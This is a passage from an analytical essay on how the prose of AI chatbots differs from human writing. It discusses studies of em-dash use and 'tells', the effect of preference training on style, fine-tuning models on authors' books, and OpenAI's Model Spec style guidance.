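Both results come from Druck's study for Graphite, the marketing agency that reported the twelvefold gap in corrective framing. In the first version, from September 2026, nine models wrote articles on the same topics as the human articles from before ChatGPT. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports on an update with ten models and 9,974 topics. Every model got one fixed prompt, which didn't ask for a human style or list any habits to avoid. The study therefore measures the models' default voice in web articles, not what they can write on request.

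A "tell" in this study is a word, short phrase or pattern with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers do. GPT-6 Astra hardly sounds like a chatbot by the older signs, but broader measures give a different result. It used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often.

| Writer | Divergence from human word use | Number of tells | Mannered-prose score |
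|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 2,666 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 2,548 | 10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.101 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | about 3,700 | 7.91 |

The divergence compares how often two collections of text use each word. Mannered prose favours metaphor and flourish over direct statement. Claude Opus 5 scored how mannered the prose was on 1,000 of the topics. Astra's prose is the plainest of the three models scored, but its word use is about twice as far from people's as that of Opus 5.5, and further than that of GPT-4.1, a much older model.

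New habits replaced many of the old ones. Of all the tells found in Sol or Astra, only 45% appeared in both, which implies that roughly 1,400 of Astra's are new. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5.5 rarely used "is genuinely", which was common in Opus 5, but used "can help you" eight times as often.

The count of 2,548 tells is hard to interpret without a comparison to a single human writer, which the figures above don't provide. The human sample presumably mixes thousands of writers. If one person had written all 9,974 articles, that person's pet phrases would also appear many times more often than they do in the average person's writing. The divergence needs a human comparison too, since even two groups of human writers wouldn't score zero. Both measures are more useful for comparing models with each other than for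 judging how much they differ from people.

We would also expect part of the fall in well-known tells without any effort by developers. People put words on the list because older models overused them, so almost any change to a model would tend to make it use them less. That would explain a fall towards the human rate, but not why Astra went well below it.

### The Economist's articles, rewritten

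The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026) used the magazine's prose as the human baseline. The journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok AI-generated summaries of published articles and asked them to write new versions without consulting the web. They compared 55,940 sentences. To avoid mistaking house style for human style, they also compared the chatbots' texts with American journalism and excerpts from popular novels.

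Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the test. The models no longer favoured "delve" but overused long words such as "significant" and "consequences". They also wrote longer sentences and used fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y" and groups of three more than people did.

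This agrees with Graphite's study on the main point, that models can lose the well-known signs of AI writing and keep a recognisable style. The two differ on Claude's dashes, since Druck finds that Opus 5 used them about as often as people. Different human baselines or different versions of Claude could easily explain that difference. The Economist also concludes that AI writing is becoming more like human prose with every update, but Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is a counterexample by Graphite's measure.

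The summaries may have caused some of the differences. A short summary usually leaves out quotations and turns events into abstract nouns, and the magazine found that the chatbots' versions didn't quote experts and used many abstract nouns. Gude and colleagues' models had only a headline to work from, so they also lacked quotations and details of events. Giving the models the reporter's notes would be a fairer test of style.

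### What counts as a human rate of em dashes

Graphite counted 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words in Opus 5's articles, which was close to the human rate. In Opus 5.5's articles it counted 0.015, or about one in every 67,000 words, which is extremely unusual. On Boggia's measure, where 1 is the human rate, Opus 5.5 would score about 0.005.

But people's use of the dash varies widely between kinds of text. In early 2023 the Pew Research Center found 0.58 per 1,000 words on dated web pages, a fifth of the rate in Graphite's articles. *AI-Generated Substacks?* (Brewster, 2026) reports about one per 1,000 words in top Substack newsletters before ChatGPT. If Graphite's human rate is about 2.9, Astra's is about 0.35, which is 88% below the human articles but only about 40% below the web pages. How far Astra underuses the dash therefore depends on which human writing it is compared with.

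Dashes have also become more common in the human baseline. On dated web pages, the rate nearly doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, to 1.12 per 1,000 words, and in the newsletters it rose to nearly five. Dash counts can't separate text by older chatbots from text by people who picked up the habit. Franzen quotes Druck's impression that some writers now change their habits to avoid sounding like AI, but Graphite hasn't studied this. A reader who treats the dash as proof of AI will now miss text from the newest models and wrongly accuse many people.

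Nobody has established why chatbots came to use the em dash so often. A *New York Times Magazine* article, summarised in Evidence Explained's *AI embraces the em dash*, suggests that models learned it from older published prose, which had more punctuation than most people use today. If so, the sudden drop in new models is hard to explain unless their developers changed the training text or later trained the models to avoid the dash.

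### Why removing one habit leaves the others

The mathematics of preference training shows why a campaign against one habit wouldn't restore human writing. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that contains an em dash and changes nothing else. With the KL penalty $\beta$ from the earlier derivation, the best model becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ contains a dash,}\\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

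When dashes are removed, any two answers without them keep exactly the same odds relative to each other, even if they contain overused phrases. The probability of answers with dashes shifts to the answers the model already gave without them. In an invented example, people and a model have three ways of adding a contrast to a sentence.

| Way of adding the contrast | People | Model before | Dashes at the human rate | Dashes banned |
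|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| "Rather than" | 10% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| New sentence | 70% | 30% | 48% | 60% |

In the fourth column, the developer has matched the human rate of dashes exactly, but "rather than" has risen from twice the human rate to more than three times. With a complete ban on dashes, it reaches four times. The model still ends up closer to human writing overall, because the share of probability that would have to move to match human writing falls from 40% to 30%.

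A developer can also easily overshoot. The fourth column requires a penalty of about $1.4\beta$, and doubling it would cut the dashes to 6%, far below the human rate of 20%. Someone who checks only whether complaints have stopped would have no sign of the overshoot.

Real training may not behave this neatly. When researchers banned common character names, for example, the rise in new favourites offset only a small part of the drop in the old ones. As with "delve", nobody outside the companies knows whether developers penalised dashes or raters began to mark them down. Druck suspects "targeted evals", or tests aimed at particular habits, but calls this a guess. New pretraining text, or example answers from a different model, could also change many habits at once.

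The very low rates of dashes suggest that something specifically discouraged them, but they don't show whether developers penalised dashes deliberately or raters marked them down out of annoyance. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and publish counts of dashes and other habits. Lists of tells would also need to include what models avoid, which a search for overused phrases can't find. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* cites Rudnicka's finding that chatbots avoid slang, contractions such as "gonna" and the phrase "in order to".

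### Training a model on one author's books

A different approach is to teach the model a new voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI and human imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing produced the human imitations. Each text was an excerpt of up to 450 words.

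The MFA writers got 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. In the first test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained the copy to produce each passage from its description. The researchers excluded the test passages from the training data.

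The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They judged which excerpt in each pair was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
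| MFA writers, closer to the style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues headline much larger numbers, such as an odds ratio of 8.16 for the 74% in the first row. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If $p$ is the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won, this gives

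$$\text{OR}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2,$$

which is the square of the ordinary odds. The first column of percentages reverses this calculation. The "six- to eight-fold" preference of MFA writers for human excerpts over prompted ones therefore means that they chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often.

The reversal is still striking. The fine-tuned excerpts won more than half of their comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

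Part of the improvement may come from differences between the two tests. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. The fine-tuned models had also trained on each author's complete works, whereas the MFA writers officially had 20 samples. That advantage matters most for the style question. On quality, the MFA writers only modestly preferred the fine-tuned excerpts. Each model also contributed only one excerpt, which the researchers compared with three human ones.

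The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning removes AI quirks, especially clichés. But among MFA writers judging prompted excerpts, the density of clichés explained only 16% of the link between a high detector score and a low preference. Three measured features together explained 25%, so they did not capture most of what these readers disliked about the default voice.

Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning shows that a model with a strong default voice can write short passages in a very different one, so that voice isn't a fixed limit of the network. At the researchers' stated prices, the median cost of $81 per author corresponds to roughly 3 million tokens of training, a tiny amount next to pretraining. The amount of text per author made no clear difference to the results. The experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4o learned from the books during fine-tuning and how much it already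 knew, since its earlier training may have included some of them.

The study also tested only style, because the prompt supplied the events of each excerpt and the model didn't have to invent a plot or sustain one for 300 pages. Each of the 30 models learned a single author's voice, so using one as a general chatbot would have replaced one default voice with another.

### What companies have reason to train for

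If a few million tokens can do this, companies could presumably give their chatbots more distinctive prose. In *Why AI writing is mid*, published in Interconnects, Lambert gives several reasons why they don't. Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other goals, and style is harder to measure than most of them. Companies avoid strong opinions on sensitive subjects, which rules out much of what makes an essay lively. Raters often earn a fixed amount per item, so they have little reason to spend long on a demanding answer. Writing also earns companies less than mathematics or coding, so none will accept worse performance in those areas for slightly better sentences. Lambert cites GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better prose but which OpenAI soon withdrew because it was slow and expensive.

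Serving an average user also works against distinctive writing. Suppose a third of users love terse prose, a third ornate prose and a third jokes. Each group rates its favourite style 9 out of 10 and the other two 3, so each style averages 5. A bland style that everyone rates 6 beats all three, though it is nobody's favourite.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' results show how hard it would be to measure good writing from readers' ratings. When judging the quality of the prompted excerpts, general readers agreed with each other at 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The general readers also preferred the prompted models' writing to that of trained writers, so a company that polled such readers about its chatbot's usual prose would find no problem with it.

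However, the same readers liked the fine-tuned excerpts even more, which complicates Lambert's account because it suggests that ordinary taste may not be the main obstacle. Raters can only choose among the answers they see, so if every answer comes from a model with the default voice, their ratings can't show that they would have preferred something else.

Lambert thinks a model with a real voice would need an entirely new post-training process, and the author-trained models only partly contradict this. Fine-tuning was enough for 450 words of fiction, but that study didn't test whether the fine-tuned models could still write code or answer questions reliably. Lambert also points out that no human will ever read much of what models write as agents, which further weakens the incentive to build such a model.

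### OpenAI's written style rules

Companies can also describe the style they want. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, used to do this in detail. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to avoid "purple prose", hyperbole, clichéd phrases and excessive hedging. It also asked for warmth, curiosity, gentle wit, a professional tone, and answers both thorough and efficient. A writer trying to do all of this at once might well produce something like the default voice.

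Some of the Spec's examples of good answers are written in the default voice. In one, the model praises a user's haiku about a hotel-room McRib as "a unique and evocative moment that captures an intimate slice of life". If developers or raters used such examples as a guide, they may have learned more from them than from the rule against clichés. Training may also not follow the document closely, since *SpecEval* (2025) reports that significant gaps remain between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour.

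On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, such as honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to people's preferences. OpenAI kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively.

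Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deletions went beyond style. Earlier versions had sections called "Be curious" and "Love humanity", which Mowshowitz argues described character. Character and style are hard to separate in a chatbot's prose, since an instruction to be curious may be one reason the chatbot ends so many answers with a question.

GPT-6 Astra came out the month before the new Spec, so the Spec can't explain its results. Under the Spec, later models should write differently for different people if they adapt to each user's writing and requests, but if they learn "what people prefer" from pooled ratings, their style will again reflect the average user's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Graphite's test couldn't distinguish these outcomes, because it used a single fixed prompt with no information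 about the user. Researchers would have to give the same model the same topics with different people's conversation histories and measure whether the articles differ in style.
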